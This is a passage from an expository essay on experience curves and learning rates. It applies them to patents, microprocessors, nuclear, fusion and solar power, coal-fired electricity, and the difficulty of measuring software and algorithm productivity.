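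In the main test so far, *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (2017), Basnet and Magee used patents instead of grids because they could find only one grid for a technology whose rate of improvement they knew. Two readers studied 60 patents on batteries, capacitors, wind power, solar cells and CT scanners, and picked out six words that tended to appear when an inventor described one part or function interfering with another, including "prevent", "overcome" and "undesirable". Basnet and Magee then counted these words in about 100 of the most-cited patents for each of 27 technologies, and compared the counts with yearly improvement rates, which ranged from 3% to 65%.

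Technologies with fewer of these words improved faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56 (p = 0.002), and it stayed between 0.41 and 0.81 in 20 random subsets of 14 technologies. This correlation accounts for about a third of the variation in improvement rates. Basnet and Magee expected a correlation of about this size, because in their theory the improvement rate also depends on how a product's dimensions affect its performance.

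The choice of which words to count may have strengthened the result. The readers found that "parasitic" indicated a real interaction 97% of the time, but Basnet and Magee dropped it because it never appeared in the patents for 12 of the technologies. It appeared often in patents on computer chips, which are among the fastest improvers, so keeping it would have raised the count for a technology where the theory predicts a low one. Basnet and Magee also excluded genome sequencing, because the chemical formulas in its patents distorted the count. Both decisions have reasonable explanations, but each affects a technology that improves very quickly.

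Another patent measure predicts improvement better. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, found that technologies improve faster when their patents are recent and later patents cite them often. Basnet and Magee report a correlation of 0.76 between the rate of improvement and citations in a patent's first three years. Citations may simply be a result of fast progress, since inventors in a fast-moving field have more to cite, and Benson and Magee reject the idea that citations cause the improvement. A count of words such as "prevent" might likewise be partly a result of slow progress, if inventors in a stagnant field spend more of each patent describing old difficulties.

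The word counts therefore support the claim that interdependence slows improvement. They do not test α = 1/(γd) directly, because the data give improvement per year and include no production figures.

### Counting the attempts

The formula relates cost to the number of attempts, while an experience curve relates it to units produced. There is no direct count of attempts, so researchers need a substitute. According to McNerney and colleagues, cumulative production is the most common one, but researchers might equally use investment, research spending or time. The choice changes the predicted slope. For example, a product with γ = 1 and d = 3 has a learning rate of 21% if attempts grow in proportion to output, but 11% if they grow only with its square root.

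If attempts grow at a constant rate k per year, whatever the output, cost is proportional to e^(−kt/(γd)), which is Moore's law. In Basnet and Magee's similar design-theory model, inventors combine existing ideas into new ones, creating an exponentially growing pool that every industry can use. Products with a higher d absorb ideas from the pool more slowly. Consistent with this model, Benson and Magee found that technologies with more patents did not improve faster. If each industry learned mainly from its own attempts, the more active ones should have improved faster. However, patents record only successful ideas, so they are an imperfect measure of how much an industry has tried.

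Output can be a poor measure of how often producers have tried to improve a process, as it is for milk. Taken literally, milk's experience exponent of 2.6 implies that γd is about 0.4. Since d is at least 1, γ would be at most about 0.4, which would make dairy farming one of the easiest processes to improve. More probably, farmers kept trying new methods while output barely grew.

The model also assumes that engineers search blindly. McNerney and colleagues point out that an intelligent designer should do better by using scientific knowledge and past designs. An engineer who can calculate which turbine blade suits a hotter combustion chamber does not have to test blades at random, so interdependence probably slows real engineers less than the formula predicts. How much less is unknown and may vary greatly between industries.

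### Why microprocessors improved so fast

Microprocessors seem to contradict the theory. They are among the most intricate products in existence, yet the cost of a transistor fell extremely fast for decades. The theory can be right only if interdependence is not the same thing as intricacy.

Whitney's *Physical Limits to Modularity* (2002) compares the work needed to design chips and machines. About 300 people could design a microprocessor with 3 million parts and bring it to full production in three years. A car with about 10,000 parts took 750 to 1,500 people about four years. An airplane with as many parts as the microprocessor might take 5,000 people five years.

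Whitney explains that chips process information while machines transmit power. A logic circuit passes a signal to the next circuit, which draws almost no power from it, so the first circuit behaves the same way whatever it feeds. Engineers would need a turbine the size of a house and a propeller the size of a small fan to isolate the two to the same degree. In any practical machine, the propeller's load changes how the turbine runs, so engineers have to design them together.

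Chips also tolerate small errors. A circuit that uses 5 volts for a 1 can read anything from 0 to 0.5 volts as a 0, so a little interference does no harm. But a jet engine's rotor must be balanced to within about 0.01 per cent or it will explode. Mechanical engineers therefore spend much of their time on vibration, heat, wear and other side effects, which can involve as much power as the machine's main function.

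Chip designers can test a few types of circuit thoroughly, store them in a library, and connect millions of copies without redesigning each one, which means d is low despite the enormous number of parts. Whitney based this argument on physics and published an earlier version in 1996, long before McNerney and colleagues derived their formula, so he could not have been adjusting d to match it. However, he did not measure d, and the case therefore supports the theory only in broad terms.

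Interdependence does reappear when chips are manufactured. Whitney notes that people in the industry usually describe chips as hard to fabricate, not hard to design. Developing a manufacturing process can involve chemical, optical and thermal problems that occupy hundreds of people. But once solved, the solutions apply to every transistor the factory makes, whereas a car maker has to solve separate problems for thousands of different parts.

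Geometry also helps explain why chips improve faster than engines. Basnet and Magee calculate that computations per second in a given volume are inversely proportional to the cube of a transistor's size, so shrinking transistors by 10% raises performance by 37%. Making a combustion engine 10% larger improves its power per unit of volume by 10% at most. In their model, the yearly improvement rate is A · K/d, where A is this scaling exponent, K is the growth rate of the pool of ideas, and d measures how much the parts interact. A is at least three times as large for chips as for engines, and chips improve about seven times as fast, so a lower d would have to account for the remaining factor of about two. Basnet and Magee caution that comparing two technologies is not a rigorous test.

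Cost per transistor is also a convenient unit because one transistor does much the same job as another, and a chip contains so many that a small saving on each is easy to measure and is repeated many times. The curve does not forecast the cost of designing a new processor, which manufacturers spread over all the copies they sell. If a single customer orders a chip in small numbers, designing it could cost far more than making its transistors.

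Interdependence therefore changes the slope of an experience curve, but the curve can still be used for forecasting as long as the pattern of links between parts stays the same and the record is long enough to include the jumps. A forecaster with a long record doesn't need to know d, because the measured slope already reflects it. Knowing the design helps when engineers are about to change it. If they replace many of the connections between parts with standard interfaces and d falls from 4 to 2, the learning rate should rise from 16% to 29% (with γ = 1), and a forecast based only on the old record would be too pessimistic.

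## Products built to order and costs that do not fall

Standard interfaces also let a manufacturer sell the same design to every customer, but many producers can't do that. A firm that insulates old houses finds different walls and windows in each one, and a power station that burns straw needs a different design from one that burns wood chips. This customisation can keep a product expensive even when few of its parts depend on one another, because some of what workers learn on one job doesn't apply to the next.

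Suppose a builder can use only 90% of all past experience at each new site. The first job gives one unit of experience. After the second job, the builder has 0.9 units left from the first and one new unit, a total of 1.9. The total keeps rising but never passes 10, because at that point each job adds one unit and the move to the next site makes one unit useless. If cost follows Wright's law with α = 0.32, counting only usable experience, a $100 job gets cheaper like this:

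| Jobs | Usable experience | Cost of the latest job | Cost if all experience carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $100 | $100 |
| 2 | 1.9 | $81 | $80 |
| 8 | 5.7 | $57 | $51 |
| 64 | 10.0 | $48 | $26 |
| 1,024 | 10.0 | $48 | $11 |

A forecaster with records of two or three jobs could not tell which kind of business this was. After a thousand jobs, the actual cost would be more than four times a forecast that assumed full carry-over. In this example, customisation makes the curve level off, so the power law stops holding.

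Real customised work probably offers more scope for lowering costs, because workers can get better at redesigning even when they cannot reuse earlier designs. A joiner who has measured a hundred kitchens, for example, will measure the next one faster.

### Sorting technologies by complexity and customisation

In *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (2020), Malhotra and Schmidt reviewed published learning rates for low-carbon technologies and classified the technologies by design complexity and customisation. According to IIT Delhi, Malhotra's university, they compared 12 technologies and argued that much of the knowledge behind a highly customised technology can quickly become obsolete. Their grid has three levels of design complexity (simple, design-intensive and complex) and three of customisation (standardised, mass-customised and customised). They grouped its nine squares into three types.

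| Type | Squares of the grid | Examples | Learning rate of one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple and standardised | Solar modules, LED lamps | Solar modules: 23% |
| 2 | Design-intensive, mass-customised, or both | Wind turbines, rooftop solar systems | Wind turbines: 5% |
| 3 | Complex, customised, or both | Nuclear plants, retrofits of old buildings | Nuclear fission: 2–15%, sometimes negative |

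The solar and wind rates follow from the exponents that Lafond and colleagues estimated. The nuclear range comes from *Too cheap to meter?* (Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues, 2026), a study of fusion power costs that uses fission for comparison. Solar modules have a much higher rate than the other two types, as the grid predicts. Wind and nuclear overlap, and the wind rate, which is for Danish turbines, is lower than the rates of the best nuclear programmes.

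Schmidt explained why large plants improve slowly in *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, an episode of the energy podcast Volts. An engineer with a better way to build a nuclear plant has to wait for the next plant to try it, and for the one after that if it disappoints, whereas an engineer in a solar factory can change the production line and soon see the result.

Schmidt also said that a simple design is not enough for a high learning rate. In then-unpublished research, he and Malhotra were finding that the manufacturing process also seems to need some complexity. A stone axe takes perhaps five steps to make, which leaves little to improve, while a solar module takes hundreds. This may partly explain why some standard goods, such as refined sugar, hardly get cheaper.

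The grid is a weak basis for numerical forecasts. Malhotra called it a heuristic, and the paper recommends finding a systematic and replicable way to characterise technologies. With only twelve technologies, the grid averages little more than one per square. Anyone who places a technology on it today already knows whether that technology became cheap. Schmidt doesn't count a smartphone as complex, because its owner could fit a bigger battery without changing anything else. That is reasonable, but someone who had never seen electronics prices fall might have judged differently.

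A technology's place in the grid can also change. Malhotra told Roberts that manufacturers once designed wind turbines for local conditions but later settled on standard platforms, varying details such as the blade coating. Experience from the earlier period would then be a poor guide to the later learning rate.

### Small units and large ones

*Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) used the size of a single unit in megawatts, which is easier to measure. It calls technologies granular if their units are small, cheap and numerous, like solar panels, and lumpy if their units are large and expensive, like nuclear reactors. Granular technologies had higher learning rates. Unit size explained 33% of the variation in learning rates, with a p-value of 0.0007, which together imply a sample of about 30 technologies.

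Learning rates are usually calculated against cumulative capacity, which can make savings from larger units look like learning. Suppose manufacturers have sold 1,000 one-megawatt wind turbines and then sell 500 two-megawatt ones. Cumulative capacity has doubled, but the number of turbines sold has risen by only half. If the larger turbines cost less per megawatt only because each tower carries more power, the calculated learning rate will still include that saving.

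Wilson and colleagues therefore also calculated rates per doubling of the number of units, with the effect of size removed. Unit size again explained 33% of the variation, but the p-value rose to 0.025, which implies a sample of only about 15 technologies. The agreement is reassuring, but so few cases from such different industries can't support a precise estimate. Neither measure shows why costs fall faster for smaller technologies. Among the products that households, transport and industry use, the more expensive ones also had many more parts, so the correlation with size may partly reflect complexity.

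Large plants are often cheaper per kilowatt than small ones. In their coal study, McNerney and colleagues use an estimate by Joskow and Rose that doubling the size of a coal-fired unit cuts its construction cost per kilowatt by about 12%. A company that instead builds twice as many units of half the size gets an extra doubling of experience, but this lowers its costs overall only if its learning rate per doubling of units is above 12%. Joskow and Rose's estimates differed greatly between types of plant. For one type, the learning rate would have to exceed 27%, while for another the smaller units would be cheaper even without learning.

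Wilson and colleagues studied 350 electricity projects and found that larger nuclear, hydroelectric and thermal plants tended to have larger cost overruns, while larger wind and solar projects tended to have smaller ones. A big solar farm consists of many copies of the same panel, so its builders can correct mistakes early in the project.

Two technologies in Wilson and colleagues' data, nuclear power and flue gas desulphurisation, had strongly negative learning rates, meaning that they became more expensive with experience. Flue gas desulphurisation equipment removes sulphur from the smoke of coal-fired power stations.

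### Nuclear power

The costs in this dispute are overnight construction costs, which exclude interest, as if the plant had been built in a single night. In the United States, these costs rose quickly. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) reports that reactors begun in 1967 cost less than $1,000 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, while those begun about five years later cost roughly $2,000. Dozens more were still unfinished in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and they eventually cost about $2,000 to $11,000 per kilowatt.

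Stricter safety rules explain part of the increase. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) traced over half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors outside the reactor hardware, such as the supervision of labour. It also found that later plants of a given kind cost more than the first. American utilities ordered reactors from several manufacturers and hired different firms to design the rest of each plant, so builders often had no second plant of the same design on which to use what they had learned.

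Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, found that real construction costs per kilowatt rose substantially in France, even though conditions there should have been much better for reducing them. One state-owned utility ordered long series of standard reactor designs under stable regulation and built them quickly. Grubler called the rise in costs negative learning by doing.

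Grubler had to reconstruct the costs from public records. In 2012 the French national audit office published the actual figures, and Escobar-Rangel and Lévêque (2015), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, used them to show that Grubler had overestimated the increase. They also found signs of learning when the utility built the same type of reactor again, but costs rose because the utility kept moving to larger and more elaborate types. A single curve drawn through all the French reactors would show the rise but not the learning.

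A technology's costs can also be low without falling. Climateer's *Which Technologies Have Learning Curves?*, a blog post on Malhotra and Schmidt's work, credits standard designs with keeping nuclear costs modest in both France and South Korea. French reactors could be cheap by international standards even while each new type cost more than the last.

South Korea provides the best evidence that nuclear costs can fall. Lovering and colleagues collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those built worldwide. South Korea's costs fell by about half between the early 1970s and 2008, or roughly 14% per doubling over about two dozen reactors. The country first imported reactors, then developed its own standard design and built it repeatedly, often several to a site. From the whole data set, Lovering and colleagues concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to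 become more expensive.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017) replied that this analysis masked the real cost of nuclear power, partly because it used overnight costs. Builders borrow each dollar for about half the construction period on average, so at 7% interest a six-year project adds at least 21% to the overnight cost and a twelve-year project at least 42%. Two reactors with the same overnight cost could then differ by 17% in what their owners pay. American construction times lengthened greatly, so overnight costs understate how much total costs rose.

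They also objected to the inclusion of early experimental and demonstration reactors, which were small and very expensive per kilowatt. A cost record that begins with them starts high and shows a steep early decline. In another response, Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues (2017) accused Lovering and colleagues of choosing data selectively. The Korean figures are particularly hard to check because they come from the country's nuclear industry. In 2012 and 2013, investigators there found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor parts, so some of the savings may have come from lower quality.

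Lovering and colleagues answered that overnight cost is the right measure for studying construction, because interest depends on financial conditions unrelated to engineering. Leaving out interest rates makes sense for judging whether builders are learning, but delay is partly a failure to learn, and buyers have to pay for it. The critics' measure is therefore better for forecasting what electricity will cost.

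The critics' objections weaken the Korean evidence but don't eliminate it. South Korea's reported costs would have to be very wrong to match the American record, and the French data independently show some learning within a single type of reactor. Builders can probably learn to make reactors more cheaply if they keep building the same type.

Forecasters still can't say which nuclear learning rate to use. If a reactor costs $5,000 per kilowatt, four more doublings at a learning rate of 15% would bring the price down to about $2,600. If costs instead rose by 10% per doubling, the price would reach about $7,300. The right rate depends on whether a country will keep one design, one builder and one set of rules for decades, which can't be read from a cost curve. *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* adds that, for complex and customised technologies, the worldwide learning rate may be substantially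 lower than the rate in one local market, so South Korea's success would not necessarily help a country that is starting again.

### A forecast for a plant that nobody has built

The problem is harder for fusion power, which would generate energy by joining small atoms together. No company has yet built a commercial fusion plant, so there is no cost record. Studies of fusion's future cost still need a learning rate, and they have commonly assumed 8 to 20%.

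Tang, Noll, Panda and Schmidt (2026), in *Nature Energy*, used a survey of experts to infer a learning rate of only 2 to 8% for a technology with fusion's characteristics. Schmidt had helped to create the complexity and customisation grid. In an article by the IET, a British engineering institution, Tang called 2 to 8% the first evidence-backed range for fusion plants. Böhnlein and colleagues write that the survey found 8 to 20% feasible, but Tang and colleagues had called that range into question.

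The difference has a large effect on cost. Böhnlein and colleagues collected figures from 56 studies published between 1975 and 2024. For magnetic confinement, the approach that uses magnets to hold the hot fuel in place, the average construction cost was $12,592 per kilowatt for a first plant and $6,086 for a tenth. Going from one plant to ten takes 3.3 doublings, so the implied learning rate is

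1 − (6,086 / 12,592)^(1/3.3) ≈ 20%

At Tang and colleagues' rates, the tenth plant would cost between about $9,500 and $11,800 per kilowatt.

Böhnlein and colleagues ran this calculation 10,000 times with randomly drawn costs and got an average learning rate of 19.5% for magnetic confinement. They also report 30% for inertial confinement, which typically uses lasers to compress pellets of fuel. That figure is much less reliable because they had no cost estimates for a first laser plant and instead added 30% to the cost of a first magnetic plant. Even the magnetic figure compares first and tenth plants from different designs, so a fall in cost that large may not appear in any single study.

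Characteristics such as size and complexity can help a little in forecasting a technology's experience curve before any data exist. In Wilson and colleagues' data, unit size explains a third of the variation in learning rates. Typical errors shrink only to 0.82 of their original size, the square root of the remaining two-thirds. If the learning rates of energy technologies typically differ from their average by 12 percentage points, a forecaster who knows a technology's unit size will still typically be wrong by about 10 points. Knowing unit size might be enough to reject a learning rate of 30% for a fusion plant, but not to choose between 5% and 12%.

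Wilson and colleagues also fitted their line to learning rates they already knew. A hindcast would be a harder test, because they would have to score technologies as they stood decades ago and predict their learning rates before looking at the results. Even then, chance could have a large effect on the outcome, because there are few technologies to test and the scores depend on judgement.

Tang and colleagues' range is probably closer to the truth than the one it replaces, because it is consistent with the record of other large, complex plants. It may still be too optimistic, because its lowest value is a 2% fall and the costs of fission plants have often risen. If companies build fusion plants, their actual costs will gradually become a better guide than any comparison with other technologies. That will take a long time, because studies typically estimate that a first plant will take eight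 years to build.

### When part of the cost never falls

A product can also have one part that gets cheaper quickly and another that doesn't get cheaper at all. The part that stays the same may be fuel, a permit fee or, when an AI model does the work, the time people spend checking it. Forecasters describe such products with a composite curve:

c(x) = c_L · x^(−α) + c_F

Here c_L is the part of the first unit's cost that falls with experience, and c_F is the part that stays fixed. The total never drops below c_F, however large x becomes.

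Suppose a product costs $100, of which $60 falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production and $40 is fixed. At the first doubling, the $60 falls by $12, so the whole product gets 12% cheaper. A forecaster who saw only that drop would expect another 12% with each later doubling.

| Doublings | Actual cost | Forecast at 12% per doubling | Fall at the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 | 12% |
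| 3 | $71 | $68 | 8.7% |
| 5 | $60 | $53 | 6.6% |
| 10 | $46 | $28 | 2.8% |
| 20 | $41 | $8 | 0.3% |

At each doubling, the total cost falls by 20% multiplied by the learning part's share of it. That share shrinks as the learning part gets cheaper. After ten doublings, the learning part is only $6 of the $46 total, and the forecast of $28 is $18 too low.

This is very hard to notice early. After three doublings, the actual cost and the forecast differ by about 4%, and even the steady cost of wind turbines typically departs from Wright's law by 5% in a single year. Three doublings would have taken the solar industry more than six years at its past rate of growth. An error range calculated from such a record would also be misleading, because the model treats the average trend as constant.

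Forecasting each part separately avoids the problem if the data exist. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* describes a study by Böhm and colleagues of electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. In one type, metal plates with a learning rate of 18% made up 51% of a cell's initial cost. The study projected that their share would fall to 24% once producers had made 1,000 times as many cells. Those figures imply that the plates would cost 14% of their original price and the whole cell about 30%, so the parts whose costs fall more slowly would do most to limit further savings.

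Separate forecasts need separate records, however, and according to the review, the data are often too scarce to estimate several learning rates without overfitting (fitting random variation along with the trend). The safest improvement is often to exclude from the extrapolation any costs that obviously can't fall.

### Solar panels on roofs

Solar power shows how the part of a cost that stays fixed can depend on the part that falls with experience. A solar module is the simplest kind of product on Malhotra and Schmidt's grid, but a rooftop system also needs someone to find the customer, design the layout, get a permit and install the panels. The solar industry calls the cost of this work "soft costs". Malhotra classed rooftop systems as mass-customised because installers must adapt the mounting to each site.

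In *Effects of hardware and soft features on the performance evolution*, a 2020 doctoral thesis supervised by Trancik, Klemun notes that soft costs make up a growing share of the cost of several low-carbon technologies. Klemun separates physical features, such as efficiency and the amount of material, from soft ones, such as wages and the time a task takes. Soft features can differ from place to place even when the products were identical on leaving the factory.

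Seel, Barbose and Wiser (2014) compared home solar systems in Germany and the United States and found that the American systems cost about twice as much in 2011. Buyers in both countries could get modules on the same world market, so most of the difference came from soft costs, including permits, marketing and labour. An experience curve for modules could have forecast module prices in either country, but not the price of an installed system.

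Klemun's thesis argues against treating hardware and soft costs separately, because hardware affects how much work installers have to do. A four-kilowatt system needs 40 square metres of panels at 10% efficiency, but only 20 square metres at 20%. Halving the area may cut labour costs by nearly half even though installers work no faster, while the permit costs the same.

Klemun, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2023) applied this approach to solar costs in *Mechanisms of hardware and soft technology evolution*. They found that soft costs had fallen mainly because hardware improved, while improvements in the soft features themselves had contributed little. Once panels approach the limits of their efficiency, that source of savings will run out, and installation costs will behave much more like c_F. A forecaster who attributes past declines to installers' learning might wrongly expect them to continue.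 Simpler permits or standard mountings could still lower installation costs, but a cost curve can't forecast when governments or installers will adopt them.

### Coal-fired electricity

The cost of coal-fired electricity changed over time from one kind to the other. In McNerney and colleagues' data, the cost of generating a kilowatt-hour in the United States fell by 90% between 1902 and 1970. More than half of that fall came from higher thermal efficiency, the fraction of the coal's energy that a plant turns into electricity. The earliest plants converted less than 3%, and by the 1960s the average was about a third. Another quarter of the fall came from running the plants for more hours a year, and only an eighth from cheaper construction.

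For about 80 years, fuel cost per kilowatt-hour fell as engineers learned to get more electricity from each ton of coal. Then average efficiency stopped improving. Even raising it from 33% to 43%, which would be a big achievement, would cut fuel cost by only 23%. Large gains were no longer available, so fuel cost began to follow the price of coal.

McNerney and colleagues argue that the price of a traded commodity can't have a steep, predictable trend for long. If everyone knew that coal would be much more expensive in ten years, traders would buy it now and store it, which would raise today's price until storing coal was no longer profitable. They tested the hypothesis that the price of coal follows a random walk with no trend and could not reject it. The typical yearly shock was about 8%.

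The fixed part of this composite curve is therefore constant only on average. Over ten years, independent annual shocks of 8% add up to a typical error of about a factor of 1.3. If coal makes up half the cost of electricity and everything else follows its forecast, a coal price 30% higher than expected makes electricity cost 15% more than forecast. If builders learn to make the plants so cheaply that the other half of the cost falls by 80%, coal will make up five-sixths of the total, and the same 30% error in the coal price will make electricity cost 25% more than forecast.

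Much larger shocks have happened. Between 1968 and 1978, a period that included an oil embargo and the threat of a miners' strike, rising coal prices alone raised the cost of coal-fired electricity by 64%.

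## Software: work without a constant unit of output

McNerney and colleagues could follow the cost of a kilowatt-hour through decades of changing power plants because a kilowatt-hour was the same product in 1978 as in 1902. Software has no such unit. Companies know what they pay their programmers, but there is no agreed way to count what the programmers produce.

Two results count as units of the same product on an experience curve only if they meet the same specification. A specification is written before the work begins and describes the result the customer wants. It is exact if people can use it to decide whether any result is acceptable. "Put these names in alphabetical order" is exact, but "Write a program that helps our nurses plan their shifts" isn't, because the nurses will discover much of what they want by using a first version.

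Suppose 1,024 shops each want a brick wall and a payroll program. The bricklayer has to build 1,024 walls, and the records show how much less the last one cost than the first. The programmer writes one payroll program for $100,000 and copies it for the other shops at almost no cost. An experience curve can't be fitted to the programmer's work because there is only one program to plot.

The programmer could plot the average cost per copy instead, which is $100,000 for one copy, $50,000 for two and about $98 for 1,024. These points fit a power law exactly, with α = 1 and a learning rate of 50%, although nobody has learned anything. Suppose an undertaker who pays staff by the funeral then asks for a payroll program that doesn't exist yet. The curve gives a cost of under $98, but the programmer will probably ask for tens of thousands of dollars.

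Once someone has written a good routine for calculating sales tax, other programmers copy it and spend their time on whatever is new. Customers therefore pay developers mainly for programs that don't yet exist. Few of these jobs are entirely new, so programmers still gain experience they can use again, but the records lack the long run of identical jobs needed to fit an experience curve and measure how much that experience helps.

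### Lines, function points and projects

The oldest unit of software output is the line of code. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, concluded that programmers write about the same number of statements a year whatever language they use. Since one statement in a high-level language does the work of several machine instructions, he thought such a language could make programmers up to five times as productive. Counting the lines they wrote each year would not show this improvement.

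AI tools distort the count in the opposite direction. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes an organisation whose AI-written code grew from about four million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, a 45-fold increase. Someone who worked there could not put a value in pounds on the extra lines. Many of them may add nothing, since 50 lines can often do the same job as 500.

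In 1979 Allan Albrecht of IBM proposed measuring a program by what it does for its users. An analyst counts the inputs, outputs, inquiries and files, multiplies each count by a weight for difficulty, and adds the results to get a total in function points. Suppose a clinic's booking program has five input screens, four reports, three kinds of inquiry and two internal files. With the usual weights for items of average difficulty (4, 5, 4 and 10), it has 72 function points, regardless of its programming language or the length of its code.

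Function points give the best long-run evidence. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Productivity over Time* (Premraj, Shepperd and colleagues, 2005) studied more than 600 projects by Finnish companies since 1978. Productivity rose considerably over the whole period, but unevenly, and more slowly from the 1990s. The projects were not a random sample, and a function point is constant only in a limited sense. A chess program that plays like a beginner gets the same score as one that plays like a grandmaster, because both take in a move and display a move.

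Counting finished projects is even worse, because a flashlight app and an airline's reservation system each count as one. Researchers have responded by using many measures at once. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) reviews studies of AI coding assistants and identifies 187 different measures of productivity or related concepts, with a typical study using five.

### How statisticians price software

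Economists can avoid counting programs by dividing software spending by a price index. But building the index requires estimating what the same software would have cost in different years, so the lack of a constant unit is still a problem. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes the official American figures in a group of FRED series titled *Price Index for Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*.

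| Type of software | 1985 | 2017 | 2023 | Change, 1985–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaged, sold in a standard form | 756 | 100 | 89 | −88% |
| Custom, written by an outside firm | 110 | 100 | 89 | −18% |
| In-house, written by the user's own staff | 110 | 100 | 90 | −18% |

Fleming (2024) explains in *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology Software Pricing and Developer Productivity Measurement* that statisticians price the three types of software in different ways. The table therefore isn't enough to conclude that learning lowers the cost of standard programs but hardly lowers the cost of custom ones.

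The Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks packaged software with a matched-model index, which follows the price of the same product over time. When a publisher releases a greatly changed version, the Bureau asks what the improvements cost to develop and how many copies of the old version the publisher sold. Suppose a $210 version with $3 million of improvements replaces a $200 program that sold 100,000 copies. The Bureau would value the improvements at $30 a copy, so the price for the same quality has fallen from $200 to $180.

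That method values an improvement at what it cost, regardless of how much customers like it. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, then takes a further 3.192% a year off the index. It bases this adjustment on the past gap between matched-model indices and its own hedonic indices, which use regression to hold quality constant. Over 20 years, the fixed adjustment alone cuts the index almost in half.

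Custom and in-house programs have no earlier copy to compare them with. BEA has estimated their prices partly from its index for packaged software and partly from the cost of programmers, mainly wages. Critics objected that wages don't account for increases in programmers' hourly output, and BEA now adjusts for productivity.

The price index for custom software depends on the correction for productivity. Suppose a program takes 1,000 hours at $100 an hour, and ten years later an equivalent program takes 500 hours at $130. The cost has fallen 35%, from $100,000 to $65,000. An index based on wages alone would rise by 30%. If statisticians assume that productivity grows by 1% a year, the index rises by 18%, and if they assume 7%, it falls by about a third. Nobody can check which assumption is right without a constant unit for measuring custom software. The slow decline in the table is therefore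 very weak evidence that experience does little to lower the cost of custom work.

Other methods show much faster price declines. Fleming estimates that business software prices fell by 6.4% a year between 2015 and 2021, compared with 2.0% in the published index. Software that cost $100 in 2015 would have cost $89 six years later at the published rate and $67 at Fleming's. Fleming also adjusts input prices for productivity, but uses more inputs and better productivity data. For packaged software, *Seasonality and Prepackaged Software Price Indexes* used detailed sales records to estimate that constant-quality prices fell by 16.8% a year from 1997 to 2003.

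Errors in the price index carry over into productivity figures. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, reports that real software output per developer rose by 150% between 2003 and 2025, or about 4% a year. If two price indices differed by as much as Fleming's and the official one, the resulting estimates of real output per developer would differ by a factor of nearly three over those 22 years.

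### Learning in software teams

Software developers get faster with experience, and researchers can measure this where the work comes in fairly similar pieces. *Learning from Experience in Software Development* (Boh, Slaughter and Espinosa, 2007) covers more than 14 years of work on one large telecommunications product, whose developers handled requests for changes to the existing system. The paper relates productivity on these requests to the kinds of experience the developers had.

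Experience with the same system helped most when one developer completed a request alone, while experience with related systems was more important for groups and larger units of the organisation. Experience with unrelated systems helped least in every case.

Some of the learning belongs to the team and disappears when its members separate. *The Hidden Benefits of Keeping Teams Intact* (Huckman and Staats, 2013) reports that when team familiarity rose by 50% at an Indian software services firm, defects fell by 19% and deviations from budget by 30%. The measure of familiarity was how often a team's members had worked together before.

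These findings are good evidence that experience carries over, but they support only local forecasts. The manager of the telecommunications product could use its records to predict how much effort next year's requests would take. Those records would be a poor guide to the cost of a new product, for which much of the staff's experience would be of the least useful kind.

### Brooks's limit

In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), Brooks gave another reason to expect slow progress. He divided programming into essential work, which is deciding exactly what a program should do and how its concepts fit together, and accidental work, which is expressing those decisions in a form that a computer can run. He predicted that no single technique would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade.

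His main argument is arithmetic. If accidental work takes up a share a of the total effort, removing all of it would leave 1 − a, so productivity could rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − a). A tenfold gain requires a to be at least 90%. If writing code takes 40% of the effort, eliminating that effort would make the whole job only about 1.7 times as productive. Essential work sets a minimum cost, as coal does for coal-fired electricity.

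Brad Cox replied in *There Is a Silver Bullet* (1990) that programmers could assemble software from interchangeable parts, as factories do with hardware. Brooks had already made the similar point that buying a program is far cheaper than writing one, and that n copies in use multiply the developers' productivity by n. This is how the 1,024 shops got their payroll program for $98 each. Buying makes existing programs cheap, but it doesn't make it easier to write a new one, such as the undertaker's.

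David Harel raised a more damaging objection in *Biting the Silver Bullet* (1992). He imagined Brooks making the same claims in 1952 to question whether anyone can separate essential work from accidental work. A programmer then might well have considered it essential to decide where in memory each number should go, which compilers now do. Brooks's arithmetic is correct for any given division of the work, but a new tool can change the division. AI systems that choose a program's structure, or ask the customer what an unclear request means, are doing work that Brooks called essential. His argument therefore can't limit what they will achieve, although it explains why a tool that only writes code faster will disappoint.

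### Tasks with an exact specification

Some computing problems have the constant unit of output that most software lacks. A sorting program either puts a list in order or doesn't, and the computation it needs can be measured in steps. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace progress on such problems, grouping algorithms (step-by-step methods) into families that solve the same problem.

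According to Fleming's summary, about half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved so much that people could use them in completely new ways. For problems of moderate size, 30% to 43% of families gained at least as much from better algorithms as from faster hardware.

The size of the problem matters because a better algorithm usually changes how the number of steps grows with size. A simple way to sort n items takes about n² steps, and a better one takes about n · log₂ n. The better method needs about 100 times fewer steps for 1,000 items and about 50,000 times fewer for a million. Even an exactly specified problem therefore has no single rate of progress until someone chooses a size.

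An exact specification makes progress measurable but not steady. Sorting improved all at once, when somebody invented the method, and a forecaster would have seen a flat line for half of the algorithm families. Forecasters also can't plot progress against cumulative production, because everyone can copy an algorithm as soon as it exists. They would have to use time or research effort instead, with an error range wide enough for both long pauses and large jumps.

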